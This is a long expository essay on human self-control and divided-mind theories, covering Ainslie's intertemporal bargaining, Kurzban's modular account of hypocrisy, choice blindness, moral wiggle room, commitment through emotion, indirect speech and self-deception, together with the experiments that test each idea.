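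The opposite danger is compulsion. A person who can't be sure how he will later judge a borderline choice does well to avoid it, and if he is very afraid of his impulses, he may start to count any failure to avoid such choices as a lapse. A thrifty man, for example, can end up unable to buy a coat he needs. Ainslie compares the accumulation of precedents to the way old bureaucracies grow rigid.

### Experiments on bundling

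The best-known test is an experiment that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello published in 2001. They first used an auction to find small, early sums of money that students barely preferred to larger, later ones. Students then chose in one of three conditions. In the free condition, they made five separate choices over several weeks. In the forced condition, they made one choice at the start that settled all five. In the suggested condition, they chose freely each time, but the experimenters told them that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Far more students waited for the larger sums in the forced condition than in the free one, and the suggested condition fell in between. The experimenters found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

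Ainslie and John Monterosso gave rats a choice between a small, early amount of sugar water and a larger, later one. When the two were about equally attractive, the rats chose the larger amount more often if one choice applied to the next three trials than if they chose separately for each trial. Since rats have no beliefs about willpower and don't try to impress experimenters, their patience probably comes from how they value delayed rewards.

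In earlier experiments with people, a bundle usually contained more money than a single reward. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the larger total might have explained their patience. To rule this out, Stein and Madden kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 and divided each into one, three or nine equal payments. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between two options, and adjusted the delay until both seemed about equally good. People accepted longer delays when the payments came in bundles, and the effect was largest with nine payments. On average, the delays did not differ significantly from those the hyperbolic sum predicts, but they were not close enough to count as equivalent.

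The money was hypothetical, and participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports similar hypothetical choices by 302 smokers, half about gaining money and half about losing it. Bundling led both groups to give more weight to the delayed sums, especially for losses. In *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, Schuhr made real payments over many months and also found choices consistent with bundling.

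In all of these experiments except the suggested condition, people got more patient when one choice bound them for the whole series. Such a choice shows how much someone values commitment, but it doesn't require him to predict anything about himself, because he has no later choices to make. It also doesn't prove that he has rival interests, because a unified maximizer who is unsure how risky waiting is can have the same hyperbolic values, which add up in the same way. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) argues along these lines that Ainslie overemphasizes discounting, and that people mostly have to cope with uncertainty. Ainslie replies that animals discount hyperbolically over repeated trials with delays of only a few seconds, and that people do so even when experimenters describe the rewards as certain.

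### Experiments on self-prediction

Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment with money, using students, half of whom smoked. They told the students to expect four to six choices, two weeks apart. Leaving the number open was sensible because the last choice in a series sets no precedent, so a student who knew which one it was would have no reason to wait. The smokers became more patient when one choice determined the whole series, and also when the experimenters merely suggested that it predicted the others. Only the suggested condition tests whether people treat a choice as a precedent while remaining free to change course. The non-smokers did not change in either condition, perhaps because they already controlled their impulses.

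Schuhr objects that the suggestion presents as fact something nobody has established and that is probably false. Students may also have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Ainslie describes the effects in both studies as undramatic and puts this down to short series and small rewards.

Another experiment gave a less favourable result. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Two days before each session, participants said how much work they intended to do and how much they actually expected to do. Before the first session, they also estimated how much its outcome would change their plans and forecasts for the second. They expected the outcome to teach them very little about themselves. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked the participants to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated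 intentions as resolutions. This is reasonable, but it leaves the central step of his theory with little direct support.

Self-prediction also requires a person to imagine his own future. Two other commentators, Metcalfe and Jacobs, argued that severe stress should therefore destroy resolve, because it impairs the kind of memory people use to picture their future. They cited memory failures in marathon runners just after a race and in firefighters after dangerous fires. Ainslie replied that these people were surely relying on resolve to keep going.

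### Refusing to reconsider

Philosophers have offered a simpler account of resolutions, in which a person with a firm intention declines to reopen the question. Bratman defended a version of this view in 1999. Richard Holton holds that people learn which thoughts tend to make them reconsider, and turn away from those thoughts early. On either account, a dieter who made his decision on Sunday keeps to it by not reconsidering, so he doesn't need to predict anything or bargain with anyone.

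Ainslie thinks this describes suppression and leaves out people who do reconsider and still hold firm. William James described someone who keeps both alternatives steadily in view and knows how much he is giving up as he rejects one. Another question is why a person would want to avoid reconsidering just when giving in looks best. Bargaining theory's answer is that reconsidering would put his other resolutions at risk. Bratman has since moved closer to this position, and now allows people to redefine a plan under temptation as long as the fear of later regret constrains them.

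Everyday evidence seems to favour Holton. People who rate themselves high in self-control report fewer troublesome desires and say they consciously control themselves less often. *Willpower is overrated*, another commentary on Ainslie's article, notes that the success rate of people's attempts to resist temptation in daily life varies widely across studies and was below half in one of them. Ainslie answers that the good habits of self-controlled people are the form resolve takes once it has overcome temptation. The surveys can't settle this, because they don't record how people acquired their habits.

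### Whether a lapse causes later lapses

If weak-willed people tend to drink both tonight and next year, then a drink tonight is evidence of drinking next year. That doesn't mean refusing the drink would help, since hiding a symptom doesn't cure the disease. An alcoholic who abstains to get evidence that he isn't weak-willed seems to be making this mistake.

When someone trying to stay sober decides whether to drink tonight, his choice can help cause tomorrow's by changing what he believes about himself. Tomorrow he will remember tonight, and his confidence will affect whether another sober evening seems worth the trouble. This works only if he is unsure of his own strength. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole build this uncertainty into their version of Ainslie's model by assuming that people remember their past motives poorly and so have to judge themselves by what they did.

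Ainslie's favourite argument for self-prediction is a thought experiment he credits to Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that he will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whatever he does now. Refusing the cigarette he craves would then be pointless. If the angel says instead that he will never smoke again after today, the cigarette is harmless and he may as well smoke it. Refusing makes sense only while his future smoking is in doubt, and Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent. The thought experiment doesn't fully establish this, because one cigarette might also lead to others by sustaining a nicotine addiction, and the angel's promise would rule out that effect too.

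In a 1977 laboratory experiment, people's craving for alcohol depended on whether they believed they had drunk some, rather than on whether they actually had. This supports the idea that a lapse can do harm through what the person thinks it means, although craving a drink is not the same as choosing to have one. Ordinary relapses are harder to interpret, because whatever caused the first drink, such as a bad week, may also cause the second.

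### Effort

Ainslie thinks that resolve becomes effortless once a person is sure of keeping it, and that it is hard only when he has a fairly good excuse for breaking it. Most psychologists, by contrast, assume that willpower takes effort. Ainslie cites studies in which Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath, and flight attendants who never smoke in the air, had no urge to smoke at those times and strong urges at others. The flight attendants are the weaker example, because smoking in the cabin would bring outside penalties as well as a loss of self-respect.

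Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, agree that people who abstain on the Sabbath make no effort, but they attribute this to habit rather than willpower. They argue that using willpower means resisting a present temptation, and a person with no urge has nothing to resist. They add that seeing one choice as an instance of a general pattern requires abstract thought, which always takes some effort.

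Part of this dispute is about words, since Ainslie also calls such behaviour a habit. He distinguishes routine habits, like dressing in a certain order, from good habits, like running every morning. Someone who dresses in a different order once can go back to normal the next day. A runner who stays in because of a storm can resume just as easily, but one who stays in because he doesn't feel like going may soon stop running, however many years he has kept it up. Ainslie takes this fragility as a sign that the runner's resolve still affects him even when he no longer notices it. By that standard, a smoker who abstains on the Sabbath would find out which kind of habit he has if he smoked one cigarette that day without an excuse. If his abstinence is only a routine, he will find the next Sabbath as easy as ever, but if it rests on a bargain, his urges should come back.

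Brain imaging may provide another test. When people suppress an impulse, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, becomes more active. In one experiment, men could wait up to ten seconds for erotic pictures that they liked better. On trials when they waited, this region was less active if they had bound themselves in advance. Ainslie expects the same reduction when people bind themselves with a personal rule. He suggests looking for it in people whose rules apply only on certain days, by showing them the same temptation when the rule applies and when it doesn't.

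## Specialised modules, hypocrisy and inconsistent beliefs

Unlike Ainslie's interests, modules all run at once, so one can lead a person to condemn an act while another leads the same person to do it. Many evolutionary psychologists think the whole mind, including reasoning and planning, consists of modules, a view called massive modularity. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban (2011) used this view to explain why people contradict themselves.

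### From specialised mechanisms to hypocrisy

Kurzban starts from the idea that natural selection tends to produce specialised tools. A mechanism that does one job usually does it better than a general-purpose one, which is why the body has a heart and a liver rather than a single organ for everything. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, add that any set of data allows an enormous number of inferences. A general system could get lost among them, while a narrow one can have facts about its own problem built in.

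A specialised mechanism takes in only some kinds of information and doesn't share much of what it computes with other mechanisms. People see a cup without any access to the calculations that produced this perception from light on the retina. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. One part of the mind represents the lines as equal and another as unequal, and neither corrects the other. Kurzban thinks that inconsistent beliefs about much more important matters can coexist in the same way, as long as nothing brings them together.

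Only some mechanisms have access to speech. Kurzban compares the part of the mind that explains a person's behaviour to a government's press secretary, who defends decisions that other people made. A press secretary may not know the real reasons for a decision, and may be more convincing as a result.

Hypocrisy follows if the mechanisms behind moral condemnation have too little influence over those that guide behaviour. Kurzban told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY that one part of the head leads a person to condemn those who break moral rules, while other parts are designed to gain that person advantages. Suppose a colleague's false expense claim triggers a manager's indignation, and a blank expense form triggers his interest in money. If the indignation has too little influence over how he fills in the form, he will denounce the colleague and pad his own expenses.

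Kurzban, in *Hypocrisy*, contrasts people with an imaginary organism whose words and actions always agree because they come from one unified system. But a unified maximizer could be a hypocrite too. A manager with a single utility function might lie by denouncing fraud while committing it, because each act benefits him. Hypocrisy is evidence of a divided mind only if the hypocrite is sincere, so the useful experiments test what people believe about themselves.

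Kurzban also applies his theory to people who lock the refrigerator at night. According to a 2011 review of his book in Times Higher Education, he thinks cues such as hunger activate the mechanisms for eating, and no overseer weighs them against what the person knows about health. Ainslie's discount curve explains the lock too, but it can't by itself explain why hunger makes a snack harder to resist when the snack is no nearer than usual.

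### Two meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the modern idea of a module in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he thought typical of one, including speed, automatic operation, innateness and a fixed place in the brain. The most important is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but that reasoning was not, because anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe next.

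Barrett and Kurzban define a module only by its specialised function, so it need not be fast, automatic or encapsulated. Barrett has suggested that some modules work like enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecules but bind to only a few. Such a module could have access to much of the information in the mind but process only the small part in the right format.

The argument about hypocrisy requires a barrier that keeps particular information from reaching or influencing a particular mechanism. Specialised function is not enough, since the heart and lungs are specialised yet constantly adjust to each other. The mechanism doesn't have to be innate or fast, because neither property of the manager's indignation affects his hypocrisy. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has proposed an intermediate definition, in which a module can draw on some outside information but not all of it. That is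 enough for Kurzban's argument if the missing information is what would expose the contradiction.

Evidence that modules are cut off from information elsewhere in the mind is much better for perception than for reasoning. For example, some evolutionary psychologists have proposed a separate mechanism for reasoning about social exchange and detecting cheats, but people who reason badly about exchange also have other social impairments. The general arguments for massive modularity are also weaker than they look. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a few general-purpose devices with a library of specialised programs might solve the same problems as many separate devices. A system can also avoid an endless search by stopping early, so it doesn't need to be cut off from the rest of memory.

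### Explanations for choices nobody made

The press-secretary idea owes much to patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand to a snow shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow.

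This shows how fluently someone can invent a reason without knowing the real one. It doesn't show that healthy brains contain similar barriers, since a surgeon created this one. The operation may also divide the mind less than people once thought. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could say, or show with either hand, where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, but could not compare pictures shown in opposite halves of it.

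Healthy people also explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out 13 percent of the swaps. After most of the others, they gave reasons as if they had picked the face in front of them, an effect called choice blindness.

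The low rate of immediate reports has replicated well. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore reported 16.9 percent of 160 swaps on the spot. After the experimenters asked whether there had been any problems, three quarters of the participants had mentioned a swap. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people picked out faces, as witnesses do, and reported 18.9 percent of swaps at once and 60.9 percent at some point.

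Many people may therefore notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, with 64 people in two computer experiments. Participants saw each picture for five seconds before they were asked for an explanation. They often did not report swaps they had noticed. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after swaps whether or not they reported them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to speak up rather than blind to their own choices.

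Pupil responses alone can't show that people knew about the swap, because a modular theorist could say that one mechanism registered it but the information never reached the system that produces speech. That explanation doesn't work for someone who can later pick out the swapped pictures and say why he didn't mention them. Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but weaker evidence that they do so unknowingly.

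Ordinary forgetting might explain some of the remaining cases, since people have little reason to remember which of two strangers looked nicer. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting is not enough to produce the effect. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that people detected 34.4 percent of swaps between neutral faces but 17.8 percent of those between sad faces.

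### Coin flips and double standards

Daniel Batson and colleagues designed an experiment in 1997 to separate wanting to be fair from wanting to seem fair. Students privately assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to another student they would not meet. One task could earn raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The experimenters provided a coin and suggested that flipping it would be fair. Ten of the twenty students flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have got the better task only about 1% of the time. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task, but the flippers rated their own conduct as more moral.

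Some students must have flipped the coin and then ignored it, reinterpreted it or flipped again. In a later version, the researchers labelled the sides of the coin to rule out confusion about what heads meant, but this made little difference. When students made the decision in front of a mirror, the flips came out about even. That fits Kurzban's view that people can hold a standard and act against it without comparing the two until something prompts them to. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people cheat as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves, and a mirror makes this harder.

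Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno asked in 2008 whether this leniency takes mental effort. Their participants could give themselves an easy task and leave a stranger with a tedious one. Those who took the easy task rated their act as fairer than other participants rated the same act by someone else. But when participants had to remember a string of digits while judging, they were as hard on themselves as on others.

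Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, found the same pattern with 150 Chinese students. The students rated how acceptable a misdeed was when they imagined committing it and when someone else did. Those who had memorised seven identical characters rated their own misdeeds an average of 0.495 points more acceptable than other people's. For those who had memorised strings like "f594jn8", the gap was 0.030. In a later study, which used a task assignment like Batson's, memory load also reduced hypocritical behaviour. Among students in a bad mood, however, memory load widened the gap between judgments of self and others.

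The results of these memory experiments fit poorly with the simplest modular explanation. If the mechanism that condemns misdeeds received no information about people's own misdeeds, giving them digits to remember wouldn't make them judge themselves more harshly. People seem to judge their own acts by the ordinary standard at first, and then use their spare attention to excuse them. This still resembles the work of a press secretary, but of one who knows about the misdeed.

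### Choosing what one can justify

Excuses matter more if people can do only what they can justify. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) formalise this idea in *Rationalization*. In their model, a person has one stable order of preference and a set of rationales, each a story that ranks some options above others. She can justify an option if at least one rationale ranks it above everything else available, and she chooses the option she likes best among those she can justify.

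In one example, a woman called Dee can work, see a film or visit a relative in hospital. She has two rationales, one for when work is pressing and one for when it can wait.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| What Dee prefers | film, then work, then hospital |
| "Work is pressing" | work above both other options |
| "Work can wait" | hospital, then film, then work |

A woman would rather see a film than work, and would rather work than visit the hospital, but she chooses only what she can justify. When the options are work and the film, she can justify either, so she sees the film. When she could also visit the hospital, "work can wait" justifies the visit rather than the film. She can now justify only work or the visit, so she works. Adding the visit changes her choice from the film to work, even though she doesn't choose the visit.

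A unified maximizer choosing among these three options would not do this, because if the film is better than work, it is still better when someone mentions the hospital. But Dee isn't bargaining with herself either. A choice that shifts when an unwanted option appears can therefore result from losing an excuse as well as from a changed bargain between internal interests.

The model fits any pattern of choices among three options, so it takes at least four to refute it. Suppose Dee can also go to the gym, and she picks the film from the four options. Some rationale must rank the film above the other three, and it still does so if the gym closes. If she then picks work from the remaining three, she must like work better than the film. She would then also pick work when only work and the film are available, so picking the film would refute the model.

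Cherepanov and colleagues apply the model to a 1979 experiment in which people could watch a film alone or beside someone in a wheelchair. When both seats offered the same film, most people sat with the person in the wheelchair. When the films were different, most sat alone, whichever film was showing there. The usual explanation is that they wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair and needed the other film as an excuse. Under the model, the same choices could also come from people who wanted to sit beside the person in the wheelchair but couldn't justify it when it meant giving up a different film. Ruling out this second explanation, far-fetched as it sounds, requires an assumption about which excuses people accept.

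The model also leaves out some common scruples. A polite guest takes the second most comfortable chair, and if the best chair is removed, he takes the third. The model would imply that he likes the third chair better than the second, because it assumes that if he can justify a choice, he can still justify it when he has fewer options.

### Fodor's objections

Fodor reviewed Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books in 2011 and disliked almost all of it. His best objection is that people who believe P and believe Q usually also believe "P and Q". If one module holds P, another holds Q and nothing combines them, it is hard to see why people would believe both together. Fodor's explanation is that an executive, an organ of inference, finds both beliefs and joins them. He thinks the executive also explains why people's actions are coherent enough to succeed, especially when a lot is at stake.

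Kurzban argues that a single list of preferences would have to be absurdly long, because someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not with tea. Fodor also objects that Kurzban will need a module for every item on the list, which saves nothing. This objection is weaker, because modules can combine. Ten mechanisms that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, each of which could produce a different preference.

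In an earlier work, Fodor wrote that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and it had better be him. Kurzban replies in his book that he doesn't know what "somebody", "in charge" or "me" means in that sentence. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a little person in the head, but an organ that combines beliefs doesn't have to be a person. Barrett's comparison with enzymes is a better answer, because it shows how mechanisms that draw on a shared pool of information can pass results to one another without a central director. Carruthers suggests that language does some of the combining.

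But the more information modules share, the fewer contradictions the theory predicts. A modular theorist can explain consistent beliefs by saying that the relevant modules shared information, and conflicting beliefs by saying that they didn't. Critics have therefore called the broad sense of "module" banal. Barrett and Kurzban partly agree. They think it is useless to ask whether a system is modular and better to ask what it computes and from which inputs. Pietraszewski and Wertz, in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021), would drop the word altogether. They argue that Fodor's modules are whatever lies beyond the control of a central agent, while evolutionary psychologists describe a mind made up entirely of mechanisms, with no such agent. Jonathan Egeland replied in 2024 that this dismisses a real disagreement about how much of the mind consists of mechanisms restricted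 to one subject.

### Rival explanations

A theory of hypocrisy needs to specify in advance which information will fail to reach which mechanism. Suppose a manager denounces a colleague for padding an expense claim, and an auditor then shows him that claim beside his own, which is also padded. If he had merely forgotten what he wrote, he will correct his claim. If information about his own conduct can't reach the mechanism that produces his indignation, he will accept that the two claims are alike and still feel indignant only about his colleague's, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

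Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that a man who disapproves of padding expenses but pads his own will feel uncomfortable and change either his behaviour or his opinion. According to Fodor, Kurzban thinks modularity makes dissonance theory unnecessary, because no single believer holds both contradictory beliefs. But that can't be right once the man considers both beliefs together, as he does when an auditor shows him both claims.

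Motivated reasoning predicts that the manager will find a difference between the claims, such as his longer hours, but will struggle to find one while remembering "f594jn8". This explanation requires only one reasoning system and a wish to think well of oneself. It fits the coin flips, and it fits the memory experiments better than a barrier does, except for the students in a bad mood.

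## Commitment, deniability and self-deception as benefits of a divided mind

Several theorists argue that losing one's temper or misreading one's own motives, though seemingly a defect that natural selection should have removed, can help in dealings with other people, because they respond to what they expect a person to do and what they think he knows. They may be less likely to challenge someone who can't back down, and a person can't let slip an awkward fact he doesn't know. It is less clear that these benefits require separate subsystems, because a single system with an unusual goal or missing information would sometimes produce them too.

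### Losing control to win

Schelling pointed out in his early work on bargaining that a party can gain by giving up control. If two drivers are speeding toward each other on a narrow road and one visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, only the other can prevent a crash, so he has to swerve. The tactic fails if the second driver doesn't see it, and both may die if he has thrown out his own wheel too.

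Emotions could bind people in a similar way. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions guarantee threats and promises that a selfish person would have no reason to carry out. The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a man has a briefcase worth $200. If someone steals it, the owner can have the thief convicted only by testifying, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. Suppose also that a conviction is as bad for the thief as losing $1,000, and that the owner never gets the briefcase back.

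| | Owner | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, and the owner lets it go | −200 | +200 |
| Theft, and the owner testifies | −500 | −1,000 |

An owner who cares only about money will let a theft go, so a thief who knows this will steal his briefcase. An owner who gets so angry at being robbed that he would pay $400 to see the thief punished will testify, so a thief who knows his temper will leave the briefcase alone. Because he is willing to lose money to punish a thief, the vengeful owner ends up $200 better off than the calculating one.

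The threat works only if the thief can recognise a vengeful owner. If he can't, he has to go by how common such owners are. When a fraction p of owners are vengeful, stealing earns him 200(1 − p) − 1,000p on average, which is positive if p is below one in six. In that case he robs everyone, and vengeful owners end up worse off, losing $500 each while calculating owners lose $200. The same happens if everyone can scowl convincingly, because calculating owners will scowl too and the thief won't be able to tell them apart from vengeful ones.

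Guilt can support promises in the same way. Suppose an investor can hand $100 to a partner, who will turn it into $300 and can then either return $150 or keep everything. A partner who cares only about money would keep it all, so the investor gives him nothing. A partner who would give up more than $150 to avoid feeling guilty will return the $150. If the investor can see this, the partner gets the deal and earns $150.

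Frank's argument therefore depends on signals that are hard to fake, such as blushing, tone of voice and the movement of certain facial muscles that few people can control at will. In 1993 he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before each played a single prisoner's dilemma in private. Players whose partners expected them to defect did so roughly twice as often as players overall. But the strangers could discuss the game and make promises, so they may have judged one another by what they said rather than by involuntary signals.

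People will give up money to punish others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject offers below about a fifth of the money, even from strangers they will never meet. That doesn't show that anger evolved to make threats credible. Our ancestors mostly dealt with the same people again and again, so ordinary calculation would have been enough to motivate punishment. For example, a theft victim who expects more thieves may testify against one just to discourage the others.

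Fakery is a more serious problem for Frank's theory. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, note that untrained people in laboratories spot lies only somewhat better than chance. If people read anger and guilt no better than that, calculating people could get most of the benefit of these emotions by faking them. People may do better with friends and neighbours, whose past behaviour they know, but then they are relying largely on reputation.

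None of this requires a divided mind. An owner who values revenge at $400 can have a single utility function with a term for revenge, which he maximizes by testifying. His mind is divided only if the anger overrides another part of him that still weighs the cost, so that he testifies while wishing he could let the matter drop. This division could be useful, since the calculating part can make his decisions until someone wrongs him. But he is worse off whenever deterrence fails, as when the thief is a stranger who has never heard of his temper. Two people like this can also keep up a feud in which both lose far more than the value of a briefcase.

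### Hints and plausible deniability

A person can also benefit from leaving others unsure of what he meant. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why someone might hint at a bribe rather than offer one. Suppose a police officer stops a driver for speeding. A ticket costs $200, a bribe costs $50, and an arrest for attempted bribery would cost the driver $2,000. The table gives the driver's costs, including the average if half of all officers are corrupt.

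| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Offer a bribe openly | 50 | 2,000 | 1,025 |
| Hint at a bribe | 50 | 200 | 125 |

A corrupt officer takes the hint. An honest one may suspect what the driver means, but can't prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, so he just writes the ticket. As long as the driver doesn't know which kind of officer he is facing, the hint is his best choice.

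The listener may miss a hint. If half of the corrupt officers do, the average cost of hinting rises to $162.50. Hinting is still cheaper than saying nothing, and an open bribe becomes the cheapest choice only when more than 96 percent of officers are corrupt.

In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker apply the same reasoning to everyday remarks such as an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings, where the penalty for a blunt request is embarrassment rather than arrest. Pinker argues that even though adults know what such an invitation means, neither person can be sure the other knows that he knows. A woman who declines the invitation can go on treating the man as a friend, which would be harder if he had asked her outright to sleep with him.

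A driver who hints at a bribe to a police officer knows exactly what he is doing, so a single calculating mind is enough to explain the hint. But hints may also make it easier for people to live with their own conduct. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) asked people about unethical proposals and found that they considered veiled ones more morally permissible and less likely to get the speaker into trouble. Permissibility mattered more when people judged whether they would make such a proposal themselves than when they judged whether someone else would. However, the situations were imagined, and people may act differently with a real officer.

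### Choosing not to know

People can more easily deny knowing something if they never found it out. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had students choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. Seventy-four percent chose the even split. In another version, there was a 50 percent chance that the stranger's two payments were swapped, so that taking $6 would leave the stranger $5. Students could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't. When the payments were not swapped, only 38 percent chose the even split.

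A student who takes the $6 without looking leaves the stranger $3 on average. One who looks, and gives up a dollar only when that helps the stranger, earns $5.50 on average and leaves the stranger $5. Not looking therefore earns the student 50 cents more and the stranger $2 less. Someone who cared only about the two payments would have no reason to avoid the information, because he could look and still make the same choice. Students who did avoid it must have cared about something else, such as how selfish they seemed.

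Participants may have chosen to remain ignorant partly to look good to the experimenters, but that can't be the whole explanation. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, and people still chose to remain ignorant. Sharing responsibility also makes people less generous. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which two people chose at the same time, and a third person got $1 only if both made the selfish choice. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone.

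A 2023 meta-analysis of chosen ignorance by Linh Vu and colleagues covered more than 6,500 people. Forty percent avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them. Some people seem to avoid the information so they have an excuse to be selfish. But people who chose to look made generous choices 7 percentage points more often than people who got the information automatically, which suggests that whether people look depends partly on how generous they already are.

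Inertia could also explain why students in the original experiment remained ignorant, since they only had to do nothing. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that people chose ignorance much less often when they had to select it actively. This doesn't rule out a wish for excuses, because failing to check is easier to excuse than asking not to know.

A single system motivated to protect a good self-image can produce most of this behaviour, but it isn't obvious how it succeeds. A student who declines to look because she would then feel obliged to share ought to conclude that she isn't very generous, and her self-image is safe only if she doesn't. A barrier between the process that avoids looking and the process that judges her character would explain why she doesn't draw that conclusion, but she might also fail to draw it because she hasn't given the matter much thought.

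People who choose not to know something can also miss information they need. A manager who never opens the safety reports avoids learning that he is endangering his staff, but he also misses the fault that will shut down his factory. His colleagues may not correct him. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find biased beliefs much easier to maintain when everyone around them shares those beliefs.

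### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people who believe what they say don't give themselves away by looking nervous, and don't have to keep both the truth and a false story in mind. If others find out the story is false, they are also likely to be more forgiving of an honest mistake than of a lie.

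Suppose a man is selling a car that is worth $3,000 because of a hidden fault. He can get $5,000 for it if he convinces a buyer that it is sound. If he knows about the fault, he convinces four buyers in ten, and if he believes his own sales talk, he convinces six. Self-deception is worth $400 to him on average. But he drives the car while he waits for a buyer, and he won't get the brakes checked if he thinks nothing is wrong with them. Believing his own story pays only if such mistakes cost him less than $400 on average.

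A single system with biased information is enough to get the $400, but a divided mind could do better. If the part that talks to buyers believed that the car was sound, while the part that drives it knew about the fault, the seller would convince more buyers and still have the brakes checked. But buyers might notice how carefully he drives and suspect a fault.

Trivers's idea had little experimental support for four decades. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked 306 people online to write about a man called Mark. They promised a bonus for persuasive writing, and told some people to make Mark seem likable and others unlikable. Before writing, people could watch short videos of Mark, stopping whenever they wanted. In some sequences he began by returning a wallet and ended up punching a friend, and in others the order was reversed.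 People told to make Mark likable stopped sooner if the good deeds came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

This fits Trivers's account, but it doesn't clearly show that belief made the writing better. Someone who has mostly seen Mark behave well has more good deeds to write about, so he would have a stronger case even if he privately disliked Mark.

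Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this problem by testing people's beliefs about themselves. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test in groups of four. They then told half of them that they could soon earn €15 by convincing other participants, in brief interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated the chance that they had scored in the top two, with a reward for accuracy. Since half the participants were in the top two, the average estimate should have been 50 percent. It was 57.8 percent among people who didn't know about the interviews and 62.0 percent among people who did.

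That result stops being statistically significant if one very pessimistic participant is excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a somewhat larger gap, 54.4 percent versus 60.8 percent. The effect was also stronger among people who thought confidence would help in an interview.

To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele varied it at random. Before the interviews, a computer showed each candidate a coloured ball. The ball was black three times out of four for candidates in the top two and one time out of four for the others. Two equally successful candidates could therefore see different colours by luck and become more or less confident as a result. In the interview, each candidate said one sentence stating the probability that he or she was in the top two. For each extra percentage point of private confidence, interviewers raised their own estimate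 of that probability by 0.32 points. About half of this increase came from the higher numbers that confident candidates stated, and the rest seems to have come from how they said them.

At that rate, the four extra points of confidence that candidates gained by expecting an interview would have raised the interviewers' estimates by little more than one point. This benefit is real but small, and it has to be weighed against the harm of misjudging one's own ability. Some interviewers had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and confidence did not seem to sway them. Schwardmann and van der Weele give this result little weight because a few unusual cases strongly influenced it.

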